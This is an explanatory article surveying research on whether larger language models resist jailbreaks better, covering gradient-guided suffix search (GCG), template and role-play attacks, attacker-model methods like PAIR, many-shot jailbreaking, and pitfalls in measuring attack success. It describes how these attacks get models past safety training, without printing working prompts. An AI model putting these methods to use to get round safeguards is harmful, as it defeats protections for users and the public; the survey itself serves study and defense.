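# Jailbreak Susceptibility and Adversarial Robustness as Functions of Model Scale

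## What do jailbreak, robustness and scale mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. People began sharing jailbreaks soon after the first public chatbots appeared, and they still find new ones. British government testers had jailbroken every system they tried by late 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

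Models have become much larger and more capable, and developers use far more computation on them. If that growth also makes them harder to jailbreak, developers get some safety without extra work. Otherwise, someone has to build and maintain separate defenses. Testing whether growth helps requires careful definitions, because "robust" and "scale" each have several meanings.

### Where refusal comes from

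Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency in post-training. They fine-tune the base model on sample answers, then ask people to rate its outputs and adjust the model towards the ones they rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls this second step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method of its kind.

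Refusal is therefore a learned behavior added to abilities that the model keeps, and it can be easy to bypass. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked four successive versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, trying up to ten disguises for each harmful request. They succeeded on every request against the base model and on 50% after it was fine-tuned on sample answers. Their success rate rose to 67% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, then to 90% after training that rewarded correct solutions to checkable problems. All four versions had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that make up the model). Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the answer pairs contained too few attacks and that the all-or-nothing rewards of the last stage made careful refusals less common.

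Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks, run them on the model and teach it to handle them correctly. The aim is adversarial robustness, meaning how well a model keeps its intended behavior on inputs chosen to make it fail. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train the model to avoid it, so adversarial training lags behind attackers who invent new methods.

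A company can put safeguards around a model as well as inside it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a system in which one separate classifier screens the model's inputs and another screens its outputs. A product with system-level safeguards like these may be hard to jailbreak even if its model is not, so the product's robustness may not come from the model's intelligence.

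### Jailbreaks, injections and access to the weights

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in a prompt injection it is usually a third party who hides hostile instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a tool's output. The user is often the victim. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this third-party attack "indirect" prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

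NIST's taxonomy gives two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, arises because models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make these goals conflict, for instance by asking the model to play a character who never refuses. The second, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model understands inputs that its safety training never covered, such as requests in a cipher or a rare language. A more capable model understands more of these inputs, so greater capability could leave more of them uncovered unless safety training keeps up.

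A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same model. The UK AI Security Institute also requires the resulting answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Universality differs from transfer, where an attack found on one model works on another.

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and trace how any change to the input shifts the output. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights for download. They can also retrain such a model until it stops refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. Black-box attackers can only send queries and read replies, but they can develop attacks on an open-weight model and try them on the model they are targeting, which is called transfer. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on one open-weight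 model and used them on another that stood in for a closed one. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests.

### Three families of attack

Most of the experiments on scale use some version of three methods.

Gradient-guided search appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, to guess which token swaps would make a compliant reply more likely. It tests a batch of swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting suffix often looks like gibberish. The search requires access to the model's weights and a lot of computation.

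How much arithmetic is easy to estimate. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and by the approximation that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, passing text through a model takes about

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L,

where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, that makes 1.4 trillion operations. Each GCG step in their experiments tests 128 candidates and computes a gradient, which they price at three further passes, so a step costs about 183 trillion.

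Fixed templates take far less compute. The attacker puts the request into a prewritten template, such as a role-play or an unusual encoding. If one template fails, the attacker tries the next without adapting it to the refusal. By the same formula, an attempt that produces a 250-token answer takes about 3.5 trillion operations, roughly a fiftieth of one GCG step, not counting the compute used to judge the answer.

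The third method uses another language model as the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's verdict on whether it counts as a success, then rewrites the prompt and tries again. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a version named PAIR. The method needs only query access to the target, but it depends on how capable the attacker is at persuasion and at learning from failure.

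### Two traps in the attack success rate

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this usually means the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. They also note that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per request.

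This is the budget trap. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 1%). Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, though no single attempt is more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that prompt injections succeed about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. Without the number of attempts, that figure would tell us very little.

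An invented model, Ash, complies with every harmful request on the first try. Another, Birch, refuses nine times and complies on the tenth.

| Attempts allowed | Success rate against Ash | Success rate against Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

If Ash breaks on the first attempt and Birch on the tenth, a researcher who allows ten attempts will report that the models are equally unsafe, and one who allows nine will report that Birch is perfectly safe. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a similar pair to argue for measuring the attacker's total computation instead. This helps, but the total also depends on the size of the model. If Birch is ten times the size of Ash, each query to it takes about ten times as much computation. Breaking Birch then takes about 100 times as much computation, because it needs ten times as many queries and each one takes ten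 times as much. The difference due to size would remain even if Birch broke on the first attempt. A comparison of the FLOPs needed to attack models of different sizes should therefore first account for the computation needed to run them.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a method based on repeated sampling scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The sampling method had 392 attempts per request, while GCG had one. They also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model. The two results are only roughly comparable because the judges differed and some of the requests were barely harmful, but a good part of the success credited to clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

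A model's lack of ability can also make its attack success rate misleading. Suppose a third model, Cedar, never refuses a request but cannot write working code. When asked for malware, it produces nonsense. A judge who only checks for phrases of refusal scores the attack at 100%, while a judge who requires useful malware scores it at 0%, which makes Cedar look like the safest of the three models.

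Real measurements vary almost as much. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages and tried them on three small models. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted any reply without a refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. They read the replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues argue that a jailbreak succeeds only if the model is both willing and able to answer the harmful request. They found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse.

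This trap is serious for questions of scale because a larger model can carry out harmful tasks that a smaller one would botch. The attack success rate can therefore rise even if the model is no more willing to comply. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of the problem by scoring only the examples that a model handled correctly before the attack. This filter was needed because, with no attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the study refused only about 56% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the largest. The filter removes failures that needed no attack, but it does not measure whether the answer after an attack is useful, so someone still has to judge that.

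Judges make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly misses on the other, the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. Small and large models write quite differently, so a gap of that size between them may come entirely from the judge's errors.

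### The things called scale

Model size is the number of parameters. Pretraining compute is the amount of arithmetic done in pretraining, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A smaller model can therefore use more pretraining compute than a larger one. The largest Pythia model that Howe and colleagues studied has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has half a billion parameters, and the dataset for its family has 18 trillion tokens. If it was trained on all of that text, it used about two and a half times as much pretraining compute as the Pythia model, which is 24 times its size.

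Capability means performance on general benchmarks, such as GPQA's graduate-level science questions. It used to rise mostly with model size and pretraining compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer, mostly by reasoning at length first. A newer, more capable model is therefore not necessarily larger. Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is another dimension of scale, and some attacks, such as many-shot jailbreaking, depend on it.

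Attackers can also scale up, by using more compute to search for an attack or a more capable model to write it.

A finding about one of these quantities does not carry over to the others. The four versions of Tulu 3 were the same size but differed greatly in robustness. A developer can let a model reason for longer without changing its weights, or lengthen its context window, which allows attackers to use longer prompts. The attack success rate against a model can also rise only because the attacker used more computing time.

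### The default claim

Xander Davies works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute. When Davies entered the field, people thought that somewhat smarter models "would just sort of understand the situation well enough" to resist jailbreaks, as Davies recalled in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). This was a reasonable hope, because many jailbreaks disguise a harmful request, and a model has to understand the request to recognize it.

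The default claim is that robust safe behavior comes with general capability, without dedicated safety work. The literal claim is hard to test, because a model with no safety training hardly refuses anything, so there is little to jailbreak. Researchers can instead hold ordinary safety training constant and vary the scale. Or, as Howe and colleagues mostly do, they can attack models on tasks whose right answers don't depend on safety training, such as telling spam from ordinary mail.

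The claim then makes a separate prediction for each kind of scale:

| What grows | What stays fixed | What the default claim predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Training data, safety training, attack budget | Larger models break less often |
| Pretraining compute | Safety training, attack budget | Models with more pretraining break less often |
| Capability | Amount of safety work, attack budget | Higher benchmark scores go with lower attack success, whoever built the model |
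| Context length | The rest of the model | A longer window gives attackers no lasting advantage |
| Inference compute | The weights | Longer reasoning lowers attack success, even without training against attacks |
| Attacker's compute | Safety work on the target | Breaking each more capable target takes more compute, and the cost rises faster than attackers' budgets |
| Attacker's capability | The gap between attacker and target | When both improve together, the target gains at least as much |

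The last two rows go beyond the literal claim, which is only about the target. They belong here because robustness is of little use if it lasts only until attackers upgrade their tools.

The claim can also be weak, meaning that robustness improves somewhat with capability, or strong, meaning that it improves so much that developers can safely do nothing more about it. A small decline in attack success as capability increases would support the weak claim, but every model tested could still be easy to break.

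## Does a larger model resist attack better when nothing else changes?

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran an early test of this question, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. In short conversations, the workers tried to make an AI assistant say something harmful. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. They made 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) without knowing which model they were talking to.

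Each size came in four versions:

- The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behavior.
- The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies, and workers saw only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
- The RLHF model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewarded it for high ratings from the scoring model.

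Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. Each of the other three versions did about equally well whatever its size. Rejection sampling gave the best protection at every size, often because the model answered evasively. The RLHF model matched it only at 52 billion parameters, so a 2.7-billion-parameter model with rejection sampling did roughly as well as an RLHF model 19 times its size.

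The RLHF trend is weaker evidence than it looks. It appears when the scoring model rates the worst reply in each conversation, but RLHF had trained these models to get high ratings from a scoring model, and Ganguli and colleagues say that good ratings were to be expected. When the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, no version showed a clear trend with size. Those ratings were noisy and could hide a modest trend, since reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues also paired each model with a scoring model of its own size, so the larger RLHF models differed both in their own size and in the size of the scoring model used to train them.

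### Comparing models from the same family

A simpler approach is to plot attack success against size for several models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) did this with seven models and found that the larger ones tended to be harder to break. The rank correlation was −0.64, but with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eight. Differences between developers also outweigh the effect of size. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 30.8% of the time on a Llama model less than half as large.

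Comparing models within a family removes much of this problem, because one developer usually builds them all in a similar way. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. To study the effect of size, they compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from six families under four of the attacks. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, but large differences in robustness between families. They concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

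Mazeika and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if it did the task badly, so differences in ability mostly don't affect the comparison. The exception was copyright, where the model had to reproduce the protected text. Those attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the smaller models could not recite the text.

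In one pair of models, size made little difference. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a suffix, succeeded 31.8% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter one. Mazeika and colleagues trained a different 7-billion-parameter model to refuse requests with GCG suffixes attached, and GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on that model. The training helped less against attacks that did not resemble GCG.

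HarmBench's smallest models had 7 billion parameters, so its result doesn't show whether size helps below that. In other comparisons within model families, larger models were sometimes easier to attack and sometimes harder. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that GCG's success rate against models distilled from DeepSeek (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. In another family it describes, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times easier to attack than a 12-billion one, although those attacks were direct requests, which test ordinary refusal. *JailBound* (2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the 9-billion Qwen3.5 and the 12-billion Gemma were each easier to attack than both the smaller and the larger models tested from the same series.

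Research on image classifiers had already given reasons for doubt. In these attacks, the attacker changes each pixel slightly to make the classifier mislabel a picture. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers to withstand such attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best accuracy under attack grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used compute more efficiently and reached 74%, but their curves flatten out near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end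 chips. People also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. All of these classifiers had adversarial training, so the two studies measure how a defense improves with scale and provide little evidence about the effect of size alone.

### A test across three orders of magnitude

Howe and colleagues came closer to changing only model size. They mainly studied the ten Pythia models, which share a consistent design and training text. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, producing classifiers of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples of a task, with no safety training. Pretraining compute still grew with size, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of compute and size.

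Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This family is newer but less controlled, because its developer has not published the training data. The researchers estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

All three of Howe and colleagues' attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the input. GCG's string is ten tokens long. BEAST, which doesn't use gradients, builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions as it goes. RandomToken, a baseline, tries up to 1,280 random strings. The researchers gave GCG ten steps on some tasks and two on others to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the rates can be compared across model sizes only within the same task.

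An attack counted only if it spoiled an answer that the model had got right beforehand. These are the results with GCG:

| Task | What the model decides | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is this film review positive? | Success fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest | Size helped somewhat |
| Spam | Is this email spam? | Success was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million | Size did not help |
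| Harmless | In which of two conversations is the assistant less harmful? | Extra attack steps generally gained less on larger models | Size helped somewhat |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful? | Extra attack steps generally gained less on larger models | No clear benefit |
| PasswordMatch | Are these two passwords the same? | Extra attack steps gained about as much at every size | Not tested |
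| WordLength | Which of these two words is longer? | Size did not help | Not tested |
| StrongREJECT | Should I answer this harmful request? | Not tested | Success fell steadily with size |

Whether a larger model resists attack better depends on the task and the attack. Larger models are much more robust on IMDB, but on Spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. Howe and colleagues also measured how much extra compute helps an attacker on Spam, and found that it helped GCG less on larger Pythia models but helped BEAST more.

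Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, accuracy without an attack rose by similar amounts on IMDB (from 86% to 96%) and WordLength (from 88% to 96%), but only the IMDB models became more robust. This counts against the idea that being better at a task makes a model more robust, at least for tasks as simple as these.

The Helpful results deserve less weight because the smallest and largest Pythia models were both correct only about 61% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%. If a model answered 22% of cases reliably and the rest at random, it would be right 61% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of its correct answers would be due to chance. Howe and colleagues' filter keeps those answers, and an attack can probably overturn them more easily than confident ones.

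Size made less difference in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. The largest Qwen2.5 model was only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set also reduced the effect of size, because larger models had written much of it.

### Did safety training cause the exception?

StrongREJECT is the only task in the table that involves jailbreaks, and larger models did better on it at every step up in size. It is also the only task where the models had already been through safety training, since Howe and colleagues used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which its developer had trained as assistants. They think safety training explains the trend, arguing that larger models learn more from each example. Their evidence is that larger classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness.

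Other results from the same experiments make this less convincing. Adversarial training improved small and large models at similar rates. Larger models that started ahead kept their lead but did not extend it, so they may have needed fewer rounds only because of that lead. If ordinary safety training works the same way, it would preserve an advantage larger models already had. Without safety training, though, larger Qwen2.5 models had a clear advantage on only two of the four classification tasks.

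If the explanation is right, safety-trained models in other families should also become more robust with size. The RLHF models of Ganguli and colleagues did, at least according to the scoring model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides better support. Its models were all post-trained, and their average vulnerability to jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion. However, the chat models in HarmBench showed no trend between 7 and 70 billion parameters, although most of them had some safety training. The prediction also fails for classifiers that only detect unsafe text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 was right 59.9% of the time and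 the 8-billion version 48.4%. The smaller ShieldGemma model also did better than the larger one.

These results would be consistent with each other if safety training becomes more effective as models grow from tiny to medium-sized and the benefit then levels off. Before any attack, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 56% of requests and the largest refused 98%, which also fits this explanation. The smallest model was probably close to complying with many of the requests it did refuse, so an attack could easily reverse those refusals.

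StrongREJECT differs from the other tasks in more than safety training. The models write free text instead of choosing a label, and GPT-4o judges whether they answered the question. A cleaner test would attack models of several sizes, half of them safety-trained, on the same task. Until someone does that, Howe and colleagues' explanation is plausible but mostly untested.

### How much of the extra cost is mechanical?

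Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker used against Qwen2.5 Instruct models of three sizes, all safety-trained. They ran up to ten attempts on each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and recorded the average compute used per request by the time half the requests had succeeded. The table gives compute in trillions of operations.

| | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
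|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to break half the requests, gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| Compute to break half the requests, templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| Success within ten attempts, gradient search | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| Success within ten attempts, templates | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Between the smallest and largest models, the resources needed for an attack rose 20-fold for gradient search (GCG) and 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against resource-intensive attacks but hardly at all against those that need few resources. The success rates support the conclusion about less intensive attacks. With ten templates, success fell from 99% to 94% at 7 billion parameters. With PAIR, in which another language model runs the attack, it fell from 99% to 97%. A second set of requests, JailbreakBench, gave nearly identical ratios, although it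 borrows some of its requests from HarmBench.

The 20-fold figure is harder to interpret because it includes the compute needed to run a model 14 times as large. Every attempt also calls an 8-billion-parameter judge model to check whether the attack has worked. The judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the size of the target.

Calculating the compute for a single attempt separates these effects, but it takes some reconstruction because the typical text lengths given in the paper are too long to match its totals. By the formula of 2 × N × L operations, one judge call on 2,000 tokens would take 32 trillion operations, while the whole template attack on the smallest model used only 8.2 trillion. Lengths a quarter as long roughly reproduce the totals for the Tulu 3 base model, against which attacks succeeded almost immediately. With those shorter lengths, a GCG step on a 7-billion-parameter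 model takes about 46 trillion operations instead of about 183 trillion.

With those shorter lengths, the judge costs about 8 trillion operations per attempt. For templates, the target's answer adds less than 0.1 trillion on the smallest model and 0.9 trillion on the largest. For gradient search, the target's share is about 3.3 trillion on the smallest and 47 trillion on the largest. Dividing the measured totals by the cost of one attempt gives the average number of attempts:

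| | Cost of one attempt (trillions of operations) | Attempts per request | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 11 → 55 (4.8-fold) | 1.8 → 7.3 (4.1-fold) | 20-fold |
| Templates | 8.1 → 8.9 (1.1-fold) | 1.0 → 2.6 (2.5-fold) | 2.8-fold |

The 20-fold rise in compute for gradient search combines a factor of nearly five that comes simply from running a bigger model with a factor of about four from extra attempts. Almost all of the 2.8-fold rise for templates comes from extra attempts, because the judge uses most of the compute and the larger target adds little to the total. If the attacker read the answers personally instead of running a judge, compute would rise about 35-fold for templates and 58-fold for gradient search. Counted in attempts, the larger model was about four times as hard to break with gradient search and two and a half times as hard with templates, a much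 smaller difference than the one between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold rises in compute.

Howe and colleagues saw something similar when they counted attack steps instead of operations. Larger Pythia models took more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number, so larger Qwen2.5 models needed more compute to attack almost entirely because each step used more. Those Qwen2.5 models had no safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 models that had been safety-trained, and the larger one took more attempts. This gives the safety-training explanation a little more support, although the two studies also used different tasks.

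Even the fourfold rise in attempts may depend on the budget of ten steps, which is very small for GCG. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, the suffix still contains some of its placeholder characters after the tenth step. Howe and colleagues ran up to 128 steps in some of their tests and found that success kept rising with compute at every model size. The 73% success rate at 7 billion parameters is therefore probably well below what an attacker could reach with more steps.

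### Same size, different training

The four versions of Tulu 3 are all the same size, so a rise in the compute an attacker needs can't come from a larger model. Fine-tuning the base model on sample answers raised the compute needed for template attacks to succeed on half the requests nearly sixfold, from 9.2 to 52.4 trillion operations, whereas making Qwen2.5 14 times larger raised it less than threefold. The two later stages of Tulu 3's training then halved it to 25.7 trillion.

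The success rates differ even more. Tulu 3's two later training stages raised template success within ten attempts by 40 percentage points, while the full increase in Qwen2.5's size lowered it by 5. For gradient search the effects were about equal in size, as success rose 23 points over Tulu 3's later stages and fell 26 points across Qwen2.5's size range. A developer who moved to a larger model and also changed the last stages of training could easily lose more robustness than the extra parameters provided.

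More safety training does not always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a newer 4-billion-parameter model, with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and barely changed the success of template attacks, but it raised gradient search's success rate from 36% to 67%. They think this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while gradient search finds strings of tokens that nobody would write. Gradient search still succeeded less often against both 4-billion-parameter models than against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (73%).

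## Why did many-shot jailbreaking work better on larger models?

Most of the comparisons so far found that extra parameters helped a little or made no consistent difference, but many-shot jailbreaking worked better on larger models. Anil, Durmus and colleagues described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), when developers were rapidly lengthening the context window. Early in 2023, a typical window held around 4,000 tokens, about as much as a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, enough for several long novels.

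The attacker writes a long fake conversation in which a user asks one harmful question after another and an assistant answers them all. The attacker then adds the real question at the end and sends the whole text to the model as a single prompt. With a handful of fake exchanges, the model refuses as usual, but with hundreds it tends to answer as the fake assistant did. The model picks up the pattern from the prompt, without any change to its weights. This ability, known as in-context learning, also lets people teach a model a new task by showing it examples.

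The attack needs many examples of harmful answers, which Anil and colleagues got from a model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. They note that an open-weight model of that kind would also work. The examples don't have to be on the same topic as the final question. For questions about deception, examples from all the other categories of harm worked, while examples about discrimination alone did not. An attacker could therefore reuse one long, varied prompt for many requests, which would make it close to a universal jailbreak. The basic attack requires API access, because chat apps such as ChatGPT don't let users insert fake assistant replies.

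### From five examples to 256

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic. On harmful requests the attack did essentially nothing with five examples and worked consistently with 256. These are some of the success rates in between:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
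| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate showed no sign of leveling off even with the longest prompts, which ran to about 70,000 tokens. Milder behavior took fewer examples. About eight were enough to make the model answer an innocent question by insulting the user more than half the time.

Anil and colleagues also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, using yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits. With about 128 examples in the prompt, all five models gave the unwanted answers almost every time. This is good evidence that models from different developers follow the pattern in a long prompt. It is weaker evidence that they would all have given dangerous help, because answering "yes" to such a question is a much smaller failure than explaining how to build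 a weapon.

A separate part of the team, using its own code, tried the attack on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of them against Claude 2.0. PAIR, the best method in HarmBench's own tests of that model, had succeeded on 2%. Different judges scored the two results, but the many-shot judge was stricter in most cases where the two disagreed, so it probably did not inflate the gap.

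### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide to the effect of the first few examples, because a model that is close to complying and one that is far from it can both score 0%. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to do so. Anil and colleagues therefore used the negative logarithm of that probability as a finer measure of resistance. It is 0 when the harmful answer is certain, 1 when its probability is about 37%, and 10 when its probability is about 1 in 22,000.

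Averaged over many questions, resistance followed a simple formula:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
- C sets the height of the curve. If K is 0, C is the resistance after one example.
- α, the exponent, sets how fast resistance falls as the attacker adds examples.
- K is a floor, the resistance that remains however many examples there are.

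If K is 0, taking logarithms gives log(resistance) = log C − α × log n, which is a straight line on log-log axes with intercept log C and slope −α. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies resistance by 2^(−α), whether the attacker goes from 1 to 2 or from 128 to 256.

The formula also gives the number of examples an attacker needs. To bring resistance down to some threshold T, with K at 0, the attacker needs

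n = (C / T)^(1/α).

With a threshold of 1 and some invented values for C and α, the numbers come out as follows:

| Exponent α | Examples needed if C = 10 | Examples needed if C = 20 | Effect of doubling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 | 21,715 | 10 times as many |
| 0.4 | 316 | 1,789 | 5.7 times as many |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 | 4 times as many |

With C at 10, raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the number of examples the attacker needs by a factor of more than 20. A higher exponent also makes raising C less useful to the defender, since doubling C multiplies the number of examples needed by ten at an exponent of 0.3 but only by four at 0.5. With C at 10 and an exponent of 0.5, raising K from 0 to 0.5 increases the number needed from 100 to 400. K is the only one of the three that can stop the attack altogether, which it does at 1 or above.

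A threshold of 1 makes sense for one-word answers. In a paragraph, any particular wording is unlikely, so the measured resistance stays high even when the model complies. In the plots from Anil and colleagues, this resistance is around 100 or more for insults and over 500 for deceptive content. For long answers, the formula is useful for comparing prompts or models, but it doesn't directly give the chance of success.

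### What changed with size

Anil and colleagues studied the effect of size by attacking five models from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. They label the models from "tiny" to "huge" but don't give parameter counts. When they fitted the formula to each model, the larger models had larger exponents. Larger models also generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer.

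A larger model can still be harder to jailbreak when the prompt contains few examples. Suppose a small model has C = 10 and an exponent of 0.3, and a large one has C = 20 and an exponent of 0.5. The large model is harder to jailbreak than the small one with fewer than 32 examples, and easier with more. Its resistance falls to the threshold of 1 at 400 examples, while the small model's takes 2,154.

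Recent data on short prompts look a little like the left-hand side of that picture. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, put up to 12 harmful examples in front of harmful requests to Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text. With text examples, they got these success rates:

| Parameters | No examples | 12 examples | Rise in percentage points |
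|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.0% | 71.6% | 34.6 |
| 4 billion | 29.6% | 63.1% | 33.5 |
| 8 billion | 21.5% | 61.7% | 40.2 |
| 30 billion | 20.8% | 60.3% | 39.4 |

The larger models were safer at every number of examples, but the attack success rate rose more for the two largest as examples were added. Image and mixed examples gave a broadly similar pattern. With text, the rate rose about 5 to 7 points more for the two largest models than for the two smallest, and the uncertainty in each rate was only 1 to 3 points. However, Zhang and colleagues had distorted the examples slightly to make them more effective, and twelve examples are too few to tell whether the larger models would eventually become easier to jailbreak than the smaller ones.

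The original size result is also limited because it covers one developer's family of models and selected tasks. Anil and colleagues claim only that larger models learn faster from examples on many tasks, and they found exceptions in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best-fitting formula had the same exponent for every model size. Only the floor changed with size, so larger models did better with any number of examples but did not improve faster as the number grew. That formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions. The link between size and exponent therefore seems to depend on the task, and nobody has explained which tasks show it.

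### Is in-context learning the cause?

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, offers an explanation based on in-context learning. Larger models tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks. If many-shot jailbreaking is a case of it, they should also be better at learning the harmful pattern.

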